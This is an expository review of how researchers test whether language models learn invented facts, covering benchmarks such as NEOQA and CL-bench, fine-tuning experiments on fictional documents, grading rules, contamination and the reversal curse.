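When the documents are in the prompt, finding the sentence that answers a question is weak evidence of learning. The question usually repeats most of that sentence's words, so the model only has to locate them and copy the words beside them. Similarly, a person who reads "Dax frimmed the glorp at Zub" can say where Dax frimmed the glorp without knowing what a glorp is. If the documents describe a fictional world, a correct answer is unlikely to be recalled from pretraining, but it doesn't show that the model could do anything else with the fact.

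There is some evidence that being good at one of these abilities does not guarantee being good at the others. *CLBench-V*, a test for models that accept images as well as text, separately scores how well models ground answers in the context, learn new knowledge from it and apply new information. Of six models, InternVL3.5-30B-A3B did best at the first two, but Qwen3.5-Plus did best at the third. This is only a hint, because so few models were compared.

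The terms also vary. Dou and colleagues, who made CL-bench, reserve "in-context learning" for the older practice of showing a model a few worked examples. For instance, a model shown three English words with their French translations can infer that it should translate a fourth, but it doesn't learn French from them. Dou and colleagues call it "context learning" when a model takes in new knowledge from long material and uses it.

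### Removing the evidence piece by piece

NEOQA uses the same questions to test whether a model can combine information from different sentences and whether it notices when information is missing. Glockner and colleagues used three of its 15 timelines to choose prompts and the other 12 for the test itself. In the main test, each question comes with all the articles published up to its date in the story, as many as 120. The model chooses from seven options: the correct answer, five distractors and deflection.

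Glockner and colleagues know which sentences each answer depends on and which articles convey them, so they can leave out the articles that convey one needed sentence and ask the question again. The model should answer when it has all the articles and deflect when a needed sentence is missing. The test has 1,157 questions with complete evidence and 2,302 versions with some of it missing. Another 2,500 questions contain a detail that the articles contradict or don't confirm, so the model should always deflect. One asks what a blogger questioned about the cost of a certification programme, when the blogger had questioned whether the programme was robust enough.

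This experiment is hard to run on real facts. One HotpotQA question is how far the parish of the house Shenley Hall is from central London. If a tester removes the document that names the parish, a model may still have learned the name in pretraining, so answering is not necessarily a mistake. In NEOQA, an answer without the needed article can only be a guess.

The score combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of answerable questions that the model gets right, and u the share of unanswerable ones on which it deflects. The score is their harmonic mean,

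S = 2au/(a + u).

A model that always answers has u = 0, so S = 0 even if it gets every answerable question right, in which case an ordinary average would give it 50%. A model that always deflects also scores zero, although it would be right on the 81% of items that are unanswerable. S is never more than twice the lower of the two accuracies, so a model can't make up for poor deflection by answering well.

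The table shows this for some strategies and models. Each model's two accuracies are averages over question types, weighted by the number of questions of each type.

| Strategy or model | Answerable (a) | Unanswerable (u) | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, and correctly when possible | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Always deflects | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Picks one of seven options at random | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3 |
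| Phi-3 mini | 53% | 7% | 12.9 |
| Phi-3 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 41% | 41.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (sample of 499 items) | about 86% | about 28% | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74% | 42% | 53.2 |

These results are from 2025 and cover models from 2024 or earlier. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B was the best of the seven open models. Phi-3 mini got 80% of the multi-hop questions right but scored below random choice because it almost never deflected. When instructed to reason step by step, it deflected far more often and its score more than tripled, even though it got fewer of the answerable questions right. The same instruction lowered Qwen2.5 32B's score from 53.2 to 48.2.

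GPT-4 Turbo was better at answering than any of the open models, but it deflected on only 15% of the questions with a contradicted or unconfirmed detail. Nobody seems to have published NEOQA scores for newer models. They would probably answer more of the answerable questions correctly, but GPT-4 Turbo's result shows that a model that answers well doesn't necessarily deflect when it should.

### Why a missing link is harder to notice than a missing answer

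The multi-hop question about the certification programme identifies the critic only as the author of an investigative piece with the hashtag #SourcingScandal. Answering it requires combining a sentence that names Selvia Renek as the author with another that states what Renek questioned.

Removing the articles about the programme's robustness removes the answer, while removing those that connect Renek with the hashtag leaves the answer but nothing to show that it belongs to the author in the question. Glockner and colleagues found that models deflected least often when only this link was missing. In that case, for 70% to 91% of their errors, depending on the model, they gave the same answer as if nothing were missing. When the answer itself was missing, most errors (53% to 78%) were distractors.

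This also casts doubt on the scores with complete evidence. A model that gives the same answer with and without the link may never have used the link. It may have just found a sentence about the certification programme and picked the option that matched. A question meant to require combining two sentences then measures only the ability to find one. For all but the two smallest Phi-3 models, answering a question correctly with complete evidence was correlated with a lower chance of deflecting when the link was missing. The correlations were fairly weak (−0.11 to −0.37), though they include the questions with a contradicted or unconfirmed detail.

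But answering without the link can be reasonable. The question presupposes that somebody criticised the programme, and if only one person in the articles did, that person is probably the author. A careful reader would give the answer and add that the articles don't confirm who wrote the piece. The seven options don't allow that caveat, so some of the errors may come from models that noticed the missing link and judged the answer likely anyway. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. Someone checking a contract wants to know what the document establishes, but someone trying to remember a news story may prefer the likely answer.

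Irrelevant articles make missing information harder to notice. Glockner and colleagues added up to 80 of them to the relevant ones. Every model did best with none, and most of the decline came with the first 20. When the link was missing, Qwen2.5 14B mostly deflected if the prompt contained only relevant articles, but with 80 irrelevant ones it usually answered as though the link were there. This is plausibly because a model can find a fact in a single sentence but has to rule out every article to conclude that the fact is missing.

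### Applying rules from a long document

NEOQA's questions usually depend on two sentences. CL-bench, released in February 2026, is much more demanding. Its 500 contexts average about 10,400 tokens, and each has up to 12 tasks, for a total of 1,899. A model may have to decide cases under the laws of an invented country, or write programs in a language that an expert has just designed. The context contains every fact the model needs, so a model that claims to have too little information is always wrong, and CL-bench doesn't test whether a model notices missing evidence.

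In one task, the context is the manual of a drone delivery system. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusty wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative left out the drone's number, the destination and the airspace request that the manual requires. The response met two of the four criteria and failed, because passing requires all four.

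GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks. The average was 17.2%. Most tasks supply the knowledge, rules or procedures that the model must apply. In the others, the model has to discover a pattern in data or work out how a simulated environment behaves. Models solved 11.8% of these on average.

A model's score can depend more on how a task uses the material than on the task's subject. All ten models solved at least 29% of the legal tasks that required finding and applying explicit provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Other legal tasks describe a messy dispute and ask for professional judgement. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower on those than on the first kind.

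Scores have risen only a little since February. In September, *Learning to Learn from Context*, by the AllSpark team, listed 27.6% for Hy4-preview and 27.0% for Kimi-K3. GPT-5.1 has reached 28.1% using the method from *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, in which the model lists the requirements it finds in the context, writes an answer, checks it against the list and repairs it. In October, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still called this the best reported result. With 1,899 tasks, each score has a margin of error of at least 2 points, so none of the three models is clearly ahead.

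There are reasons to be cautious about this list. The AllSpark team ran the judge at a low reasoning effort and had to change the brackets in its prompt because the official version triggered OpenAI's content filter. The list has no models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Hy4-preview comes from Tencent, whose Hunyuan team built CL-bench with Fudan University. The model is newer than the published tasks, so Tencent could have trained on them. There is no sign that it did, but a top score for an outside model would be more convincing. Tencent released the full Hy4 in November, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*, but no CL-bench score for it seems to be available.

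What counts as a good score is also unclear, because nobody has measured how well people do. Dou and colleagues point out that the experts who wrote the contexts can't be test subjects, and that other people may lack the background to understand the material.

### What all-or-nothing grading hides

Many failures on CL-bench are near misses. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort met 76% of individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by exactly one criterion, and counting those as solved would raise its score to about 37%.

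Three quarters of those single misses concerned form or procedure rather than content. For example, a context about event logs may require the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever an event number is missing. A model fails if it reports the gap in its own words. In a physics task, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, but failed because it didn't justify the direction it assumed for the field or state the units of the position data.

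*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* treats such requirements as part of what a model has to learn, since nearly all of them are traceable to the context. That is persuasive for the warning label, which is an invented rule, but less so for the units, which a physics teacher would ask for whatever the context said. In either case, the low scores don't mean that models can't find the relevant material. None of twelve methods meant to improve retrieval, self-correction or checking raised the share of solved tasks by more than one point. But when the prompt told GPT-5.1 to list the requirements, its lists covered 94% of the criteria on form and procedure. The model could find most of the requirements, but it didn't reliably follow them unless it was made to look for them first.

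The grading rule strongly affects scores on *CL-bench Life*. GPT-5.4, the best model when the benchmark was released, solved 19.3% of the tasks, but it would have solved about 77% if meeting 60% of the criteria were enough.

The same rule affects the blind test. Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them. This looks like proof that the model could do almost nothing without the context, but all-or-nothing grading can produce such a figure even if the model meets many criteria. If it meets each of k criteria with probability q, and the criteria are independent, it solves the task with probability

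qᵏ.

The average task has about 17 criteria. If q = 0.7, the model would meet 70% of the criteria but solve only 0.2% of such tasks.

Some criteria are easy to meet without reading the documents, which the AllSpark team allowed for in its gap check. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) describes the format of CL-bench's criteria as "must include / must not include / must be formatted as". A model that has never read the drone manual may well leave out a forbidden phrase by accident. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* estimates that 23% of the criteria on form and procedure can be inferred from the user's question alone. It also counts only 23% of all criteria as clearly testing content.

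We can't use the formula to work out how many criteria GPT-5.1 met without the contexts, because the criteria aren't independent. With the contexts, the model met 76% of them. If they were independent, it would have solved about 1% of the tasks, but it solved 22.6%, because its misses were concentrated in some tasks and absent from others. Its misses without the contexts could be concentrated in the same way or spread across all the tasks. If a model could guess 16 of the 17 criteria in every task and needed the context only for the last one, it would meet 94% of the criteria without the context but solve no tasks.

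A blind score near zero therefore shows that almost every task requires something from its context, but not how much. Dou and colleagues could settle this by publishing the share of individual criteria that GPT-5.1 met without the context. Readers could also use that share to correct the criterion scores for guessing. If it were 40%, for instance, the rise to 76% with the context would mean that the context removed 60% of the misses, compared with only 20% if the share were 70%.

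### How much of CL-bench is fictional?

Dou and colleagues call CL-bench "contamination-free". They explain that its experts obtained new knowledge by inventing it, altering real content, or choosing real material that is too specialised or too recent to appear much in pretraining data. They don't say how many contexts came from each method.

The AllSpark team classified all 500 contexts and counted 277 public documents, 36 modified ones, 184 fictional contexts and 3 unclear cases. The team calls this a rough, unofficial estimate, but even a fairly large error would leave fictional contexts in the minority. However, the 187 fictional or unclear contexts account for 1,063 of the tasks (56%), and the 313 public or modified ones for 836.

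In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, a criterion requires the answer to state the production budget of the film *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, as given in one of the documents in the context. The source is public and the film came out in 2015, so a model might know the figure without reading the document.

The AllSpark team's baseline model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 17.5% of the tasks on fictional or unclear contexts and 9.0% of those on public or modified ones. If models were getting many answers from memory, higher scores on public documents would be expected. The gap is too large to be chance, even after accounting for the similarity of results on tasks that share a context.

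The most likely explanation is that the tasks on public documents are harder, as the AllSpark team suggests. A technical standard or a company filing serves many purposes and contains many exceptions irrelevant to the task. Someone who invents a legal system for a test has less reason to write such material. Context length may also matter. In Dou and colleagues' results, most models solved 25% to 35% of the tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000. The AllSpark team doesn't compare the two groups' context lengths or kinds of task, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

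What the model already knew could also have misled it where an expert had altered a real document. But there are only 36 such contexts, too few to explain much of the gap.

The lower score on public documents doesn't show that they are free of contamination. Memory might have raised the model's score on them from, say, 6% to 9%. The blind test limits how much pure recall can explain, at least for GPT-5.1. Even if all nine tasks it solved blind had come from public or modified documents, they would make up only about 2% of such tasks in the sample. But memory can also help a model that has the document in its prompt, for instance by supplying a rule the model overlooked. Measuring this effect would require giving models the same tasks with real and with invented names, as Gu and colleagues did with their parallel worlds.

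"Contamination-free" is therefore too strong a description of the whole set. It fits the 184 fictional contexts, at least for models that finished training before the set came out. For the specialised or recent public documents, it means only that a model is unlikely to have read much about them, and this becomes less true as newer models train on newer web pages. "Context-dependent" would be more accurate, because the blind test supports it for all three kinds of source.

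Anyone using CL-bench as a fictional-world test should report scores on the fictional contexts separately. For the AllSpark team's baseline model, the overall score of 13.7% is an average of two quite different results. A model could raise its overall score by getting better at reading long public standards without getting better at learning invented rules.

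## What is measured when the facts are taught by fine-tuning?

A model that scores higher after training on the fictional documents may have learned the facts, but other changes to its weights can also raise its score.

Suppose a model trained on documents about the Ring of Silence Protocol correctly answers that the first pilot test took place at Lake Ypsilon. There are several possible causes, and each needs its own control. The model may have memorised a sentence and be completing it word for word. It may have learned the fact, so that it can answer however the question is worded. It may have learned that engineers in these stories tend to test things at lakes, and chosen the only lake among the options. Or, if the training included questions, it may just have become better at answering this kind of question.

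| Cause of a higher score | What the model can now do | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memory | Continue a training sentence word for word | Ask in wording that the training text never uses |
| Fact learning | Answer about the events it trained on, but not about others | Compare trained events with held-out events |
| Distributional learning | Pick typical answers for any event in the same style | Measure the rise on held-out events alone |
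| Practice with the question format | Answer this type of question better on any subject | Train on questions about some events and test on others, or leave questions out of training |

Any further training might have helped, so researchers check this by training a copy of the model on ordinary text only.

### A little fiction among ordinary web text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained base models from the Llama and Gemma families, which had been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions. Each training step used 128 pieces of text, of which 5% on average (about six) were fictional documents and the rest ordinary web text. The training text contained none of the questions, so the models got no practice with their format.

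The low share of fiction was deliberate. At 50% and 100%, the models seemed to go straight to memorising the documents word for word. At 5%, they also got better for a time at predicting related documents they had not seen. Most of the experiments stop after 500 steps, or about three passes through the documents, well before the strongest models could recite all the endings.

To check for verbatim memory, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a document and had it write the last 50 tokens. The models almost never got these endings right before training, and they never improved on documents kept out of training. So the models could not recite documents they hadn't trained on.

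The researchers then divided the material in several ways:

- In the event split, the model trains on the documents about two thirds of the events and sees nothing about the rest.
- In the document split, it trains on every event, but one document in each style is missing.
- In a style split, it trains on every event in four styles, and all documents in the fifth style (news articles, for example) are missing.
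- In the fact-sheet split, it trains on two thirds of the fact sheets instead of the documents.

Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose most with the document and style splits, less with the event split and least with the fact sheets. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. A copy of Llama-3.2-1B that trained only on web text didn't improve, so the fiction caused the gains. A control with the 8-billion-parameter model would have been better, since the most detailed results come from that model, but ordinary web text would be unlikely to teach it about invented events.

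The fact-sheet result is the most surprising, because a fact sheet lists the people, places and dates directly. The models memorised most of the sheets almost perfectly, yet they gained less usable knowledge from them than from the other kinds of text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that language models learn facts better from varied text than from tidy lists.

Their experiment can't show that terseness was the problem, though, and they acknowledge that they didn't separate its effect from that of the small number of sheets. The model trained on about 66 sheets, compared with about 1,000 documents in the event split. With fiction fixed at 5% of the training data, it went through the sheets more than 40 times in 500 steps. The sheets may also lack some of the answers, because GPT-4o could add details when it wrote the documents, and it then wrote the questions from those documents. A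 fairer comparison would use fifteen differently worded fact sheets per event, all containing the answers.

### The gain on events the model never saw

The event split allows the most important comparison. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Trained events | Held-out events |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,984 | 1,052 |
| Right before training | 633 (31.9%) | 321 (30.5%) |
| Gained (wrong before, right after) | 357 | 183 |
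| Lost (right before, wrong after) | 91 | 47 |
| Right after training | 899 (45.3%) | 457 (43.4%) |
| Net gain | 13.4 points | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about. For instance, it came to choose Thomas Bright as the discoverer of the Waterfall Whisper phenomenon, which belongs to a held-out event, without having seen any document about him. It had probably learned that the answer to a "who" question in this kind of text is a person's name.

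The gains differ by 0.5 points. To see how much of that could be chance, count +1 for each question gained, −1 for each question lost and 0 for the others. With n questions, g gained and l lost, the average change is m = (g − l)/n, and its standard error is

√{[(g + l)/n − m²]/n}.

The standard error is 1.02 points for the trained events and 1.39 points for the held-out events. The two sets of questions are separate, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.02² + 1.39²), or about 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of the trained events runs from about −2.9 to 3.9 points. Even at the top of that range, fact learning would account for less than a third of the 13.4-point gain.

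This calculation treats the questions as independent, but each event has about 30 questions. If the changes on questions about the same event had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would double to about 3.4 points. The advantage could then be as large as 7 points, about half of the gain. The experiment shows that much of the gain has another source, but it is too small to rule out that the model learned some facts.

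A study without held-out events would have reported a gain of 13.4 points with a standard error of 1.0, no gain from web text alone, and larger gains in larger models. It would almost certainly have concluded that the documents taught the model hundreds of facts, but the same reasoning would imply that the model also learned facts from documents it never saw.

The model improved more on questions whose answer appears word for word in the source document, whether or not it had been trained on the event. For trained events, it later got right 34.6% of these questions that it had first got wrong, compared with 12.4% of the others. For held-out events, the figures were 32.0% and 12.1%. Looking only at the trained events would therefore have strengthened the mistaken conclusion that the model was remembering what it had read. Answers that appear word for word must be easier to pick out, perhaps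 because more of them are short names.

The badly chosen distractors don't explain the result either. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues left out the questions on which the model had merely dropped the misfit option "Western and Eastern", it learned 21.0% of the remaining questions on trained events and 19.1% on held-out ones. This difference, too, could easily be due to chance.

They conclude that their models learned mainly from the distribution of the text, and that the small advantage on trained events might come from fact learning but doesn't prove it. The document split, in which the model reads about every event, raised accuracy more than the event split did, which hints at fact learning. But the model also reads about 50% more events in the document split, and this could improve its distributional learning too.

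Held-out events are an imperfect control if they resemble the trained ones too closely. If two stories share a plot or a kind of place, a fact from one may help the model answer questions about the other, and subtracting the held-out gain then removes some real learning. The held-out third might also happen to be easier than the rest. Training a second model on a different two thirds would deal with this second problem, because the same event could then be compared when trained and when held out.

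### Facts chosen at random

Distributional learning matters less if typical answers are no more likely to be right than any others. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) uses biographies of 100,000 invented people. A program picks each person's date of birth, birth city, university, subject and employer independently. There are 67,200 possible dates of birth and between 100 and 1,000 values for each of the other attributes, so a model that knows only what these biographies are generally like will rarely guess correctly. The main exception is the city where a person works, which depends on the employer and is often New York.

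Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch, so the models had to learn the question format as well as the facts. They trained the models on everyone's biography, then on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The models could therefore learn the format without training on any of the test questions.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured learning on similar biographies without asking questions. Every sentence gives the person's name and the type of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai," so the loss on the value shows how well the model has learned the fact. This loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the value.

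The researchers compare this loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the lowest average loss possible for a model that has learned how common each value is but nothing about any individual. This baseline equals −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of people with value i. For 200 equally common birthplaces, it is ln 200, or about 5.3. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people. To rule out verbatim memory, the researchers test each person with sentence templates that they never used for that person in training.

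The models learned these biographies in three phases. They very quickly learned how common each value was, which brought them to the baseline. Then they stopped improving for a long time before they began to learn who was born where. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. A tester who stopped during the plateau would see only distributional learning and might wrongly conclude that the model can't learn facts.

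The same delay may not explain Llama's result, even though Llama made only about three passes through the documents. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the delay to the model still building its internal mechanism for looking up a fact by name, and Llama should have acquired one in pretraining. Repeating the comparison with held-out events over a longer run would show whether Llama learns the facts later.

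They also found that a model starts making confident mistakes about unfamiliar people at the same time as it starts learning about familiar ones. Its loss on unfamiliar people then rises above the baseline. Using that loss as the comparison would make fact learning look larger than it was, so the baseline is safer when measuring loss. Accuracy is less affected, because a confident wrong guess counts the same as a hesitant one.

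Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on new people, its knowledge of those it had learned earlier collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies into the training data helped only partly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues checked for this damage with TriviaQA, a set of questions about real facts. Their models became slightly worse at it, but so did the copy trained only on web text.

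### Repetition, rewording and the share of the mix

How a fact appears in training can decide whether the model learns it in a usable form. Allen-Zhu and Li changed only the presentation of the biographies, with these results for the people whose questions they had kept out of training:

| Training text for each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, always in the same order | 41% |
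| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

When each person had one biography, the models could predict over 99% of the attributes when reading the biographies, and a model with all its weights trained could answer nearly every question about the people in the training half, but it still failed on questions about the other half. Neither a larger model nor 1,350 passes through the text solved the problem. Most of the 9.7% of answers that were correct for the other half were dates of birth, which always followed the name directly and which the models got right 33% of the time.

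To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each attribute from the model's internal activity. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier could hardly identify the employer until just before the text named it. The model had apparently tied the employer to the whole preceding passage instead of to the person. When each person had varied biographies, the classifier could identify the employer almost perfectly as soon as the person's name appeared. A low score in a fine-tuning test may therefore mean that the model stored the sentences but can't retrieve the facts when a question supplies only a name.

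Some repetition is still necessary, because models forget. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 passages on subjects such as the government of Mars. They resumed pretraining OLMo, an open model, from intermediate checkpoints and inserted the passages among its usual data. Some passages appeared only once, while others appeared ten times, once every 100 steps, either verbatim or reworded.

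For each passage, the study measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of an exact sentence from the text, a paraphrase, and a statement combining several sentences. These probabilities rose almost immediately after each exposure, then fell until the next one. The rise was largest for the exact sentence and smallest for the combined statement. The timing shows that the inserted text caused the rises, but the timing alone doesn't show whether the model was responding to the facts or to the passages' shared style.

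Identical repetition raised the probabilities more than rewording, but the model generally forgot the repeated text faster. After 2,000 steps, the two methods had reached similar levels. The difference in forgetting was small, and on the latest saved version of the model it disappeared for paraphrases and reversed for combined statements. The evidence for varied wording therefore comes mainly from the biographies, where it made facts usable, and less from how long the model remembers them.

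The timing of the test also matters. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept adding fiction until the last training step, so the models had just seen it when they were tested. Had training continued on web text alone for another thousand steps, the scores would probably have been lower. Chang and colleagues also found that smaller batches led to a larger immediate gain and faster forgetting. They compared their usual batch of 2,048 pieces of text with one of 128, the size Kirchenbauer and colleagues used.

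In these experiments, the fictional documents make up a far larger share of the training data than documents about a single fact normally would in pretraining. At a share of 5%, each document recurs about every 150 steps. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether the same documents would have any effect at a share of 0.0005%. Chang and colleagues suspect that if exposures to a fact are too far apart, the model forgets each one before the next and never learns the fact.

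### Training on questions

Adding questions to the training text can raise scores as much as rewording the documents. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on the biographies together with questions about half of the people, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with a single biography per person. The model first learned the answers for the people it had questions about, then gradually connected those answers with the biographies, and finally did the same for everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. But because the attributes are random, the model must have taken the answers for the other half from their biographies, and the questions taught it to store those facts so that it could retrieve them.

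Invented news gives a more realistic case. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote short news items, almost entirely by hand, with questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4. The answer, 28, isn't in the item, so a model can't answer by repeating the text.

Qwen2.5 models with at least three billion parameters usually answered well when the item was in the prompt, but did poorly after training on the item alone. Park and colleagues therefore had each model write its own training material from the item, as paraphrases, implications, or questions and answers. Questions and answers worked best. The model wrote a question about the item, answered it in a separate conversation with the item in the prompt, and then trained on the question and answer without the item.

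In mathematics and coding, the larger models trained in this way scored almost as well as they did with the item in the prompt. A clear gap remained in the other subjects (discoveries, records and events). Paraphrases helped little, although they had a large effect on the biographies. The tests measure different abilities, since a model that knows what addiplication means may not use the definition when it has to calculate.

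Each subject has only 75 questions on 15 news items. Even if the questions were independent, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so only large differences between the methods are reliable. Not every item is hypothetical. One published example, Donald Trump's launch of a cryptocurrency called $TRUMP, took place in January 2025, and newer models may know about it.

Putting the news item before the question in each training example almost stopped the models from learning. Park and colleagues call this "contextual shadowing". A likely reason is that training changes the weights more when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The model might give the answer a probability of 0.98 with the item in context, for a loss of 0.02, but only 0.05 without it, for a loss of 3.0. A tester who trained a model on documents and questions joined together could therefore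 mistake a failure caused by the layout for a failure of the model.

Fine-tuning also often made the models worse at using the same news when it was in the prompt, though longer training often restored this ability. An informed test run on the fine-tuned model can therefore make sound questions look faulty, so it is safer to use the original model.

More recent work confirms that questions are effective training material, but makes it less clear what they teach. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) had Llama models write training material from a collection of texts and used up to 700 million tokens of it to train an 8-billion-parameter model. When the same model wrote both kinds of material, training on questions and answers led to better reading-comprehension scores than training on documents. The paper recommends using both. Some of the advantage could come from practice in answering comprehension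 questions. Training another copy of the model on questions about unrelated texts would show how much.

*SPA* (2026) also expands a small collection into a much larger one, but never uses the test questions to do it. This keeps the method from being tailored to the test, though it would not remove the effect of practice if the generated text contained similar kinds of questions.

Practice alone can raise scores substantially. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark team trained a model to work with altered public documents and then tested it on CL-bench, which supplies the material in the prompt. On the fictional contexts, its score rose from 17.5% to 31.1%, and further training with rewards brought it to 32.9%. The model had become better at applying whatever it read, without being taught the contents of these invented worlds. In a fine-tuning test without the right control, such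 a gain could be mistaken for new knowledge.

### Questions that run in the wrong direction

A model can also learn a fact and fail the test because the question reverses the order in which the fact was taught. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as one naming Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. In one group of 30 facts the description always came before the name, and in another the name always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the names and descriptions were paired at random to avoid contamination and conflicts with what models already knew.

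After training on facts that put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of test prompts that began with the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of prompts that began with the name. When the training facts put the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and zero in the other. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because describing someone exactly is harder than naming them.

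An all-or-nothing score might hide partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also looked at probabilities. They gave the model a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same training set. A model that had learned only what kind of names appear in the training set would give both the same probability, and this is what they found in the reversed direction. The random name controls for distributional learning within a single question, without keeping any facts out of training.

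The same models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt. The failure is also not inherent in language models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved results on such tasks by training a model on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

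These are older models, but question writers should still record whether each question follows the order of the training text or reverses it. If every document says that engineers tested the protocol at Lake Ypsilon, "Where did they test it?" follows the order of the text, and "What did they test at Lake Ypsilon?" reverses it. Averaging the two kinds of question together may give a score that describes neither. Real documents usually mention a fact in both orders, so a tester who wants to imitate ordinary training data should write documents that do the same.

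### New combinations of the same rules

The controls change when the training text teaches rules instead of separate facts. *ORDER* trains models on its invented physics, including 70 worked scenes, and then tests whether they can put objects in a safe order, both in those scenes and in 183 new ones. A model that had only memorised the 70 scenes would improve on those but not on the new ones. The table gives the share of object pairs in the right order, first for seen scenes and then for unseen ones. Random ordering scores 0.50.

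| Model | Before training | Plain training on the text | Best of seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.79 / 0.74 |

With the best method, each model improved substantially on both groups of scenes. *ORDER* takes this as evidence that the models have learned how the invented world works. Equal gains counted against learning for Llama's held-out events because the training text did not cover those events, and knowing the facts of the other stories should not have helped. Here, however, the text contained the rules for the unseen scenes, so a model that had learned them should do well on both groups.

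The unseen scenes rule out memorising individual scenes as the main cause, but not every shortcut. If red objects usually come first in the answers, a model could improve on both groups just by learning that pattern. Plain training had little effect, and the best method for each model includes practice with questions accompanied by relevant and misleading passages, so some of the gain may come from practice at this kind of task. The missing control is to train a copy of the model on a second invented physics, in the same formats, and then have it order scenes under the first. Any gain would come from practice or from general features of such worlds.

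The scores are also less exact than the table suggests. The significance test that *ORDER* reports for GPT-4.1 implies a standard error of about 0.04 on the unseen scenes, which would make it about 0.06 on the 70 seen scenes. Small differences between the groups, such as Qwen's 0.79 and 0.74, could therefore easily be due to chance. Choosing the best of seven methods by its score on the same scenes also tends to inflate that score, although chance could hardly explain a gain of 0.26.

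The multiple-choice part of *ORDER* is a weaker test of learning. GPT-4.1 scored 70% on it, weighted for difficulty, without having seen any of the rules. Training raised Qwen's score from 57% to as much as 87.5%, but the method that did so did not give Qwen its best results on the scenes. Another method gave Mistral some of its lowest losses on the text but reduced its multiple-choice score to 1.8%, with no warning in the training curves.

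## Do findings about invented facts hold for real ones?

Researchers have compared invented and real facts in reading tests, two-step reasoning and experiments on forgetting. When the prompt includes the right documents, models handle both kinds of fact about equally well. After fine-tuning, they often handle one kind better than the other, but how a model learned a fact seems to matter more than whether the fact is invented.

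### The same world under two sets of names

Gu and colleagues built their parallel worlds from Wikidata. Their pipeline samples a connected network of facts, such as that Ryan Reynolds comes from Vancouver and that the city is named after George Vancouver. It then gives every person, place and organisation an invented name and changes the dates. Each new name fits the type of thing it refers to, and related names change together, so when Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

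A language model writes the documents with invented names, and the pipeline then replaces each invented name with the corresponding real one, so the two versions have the same sentences apart from the names. Each version has over 6,000 documents, 161,000 facts and 1,200 multi-hop questions. For example, one question in the real version is who the city where Ryan Reynolds was born is named after. The invented version has the same question about Derek Veylan, who comes from Metronis, and the answer is Altheon Metronis.

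The knowledge advantage gap is the difference between the two scores,

KA = P_R − P_S,

where P_R is the score with real names and P_S the score with invented ones. Gu and colleagues measured it for six models under four conditions. The changes in the table are relative to the gap without documents.

| What the model gets | Knowledge advantage gap |
|---|---|
| No documents | About 20 points (about 20 F1 against nearly 0) |
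| Documents from one search | Wider by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Searches that alternate with reasoning | Narrower by 5.2 and 10.3 points |
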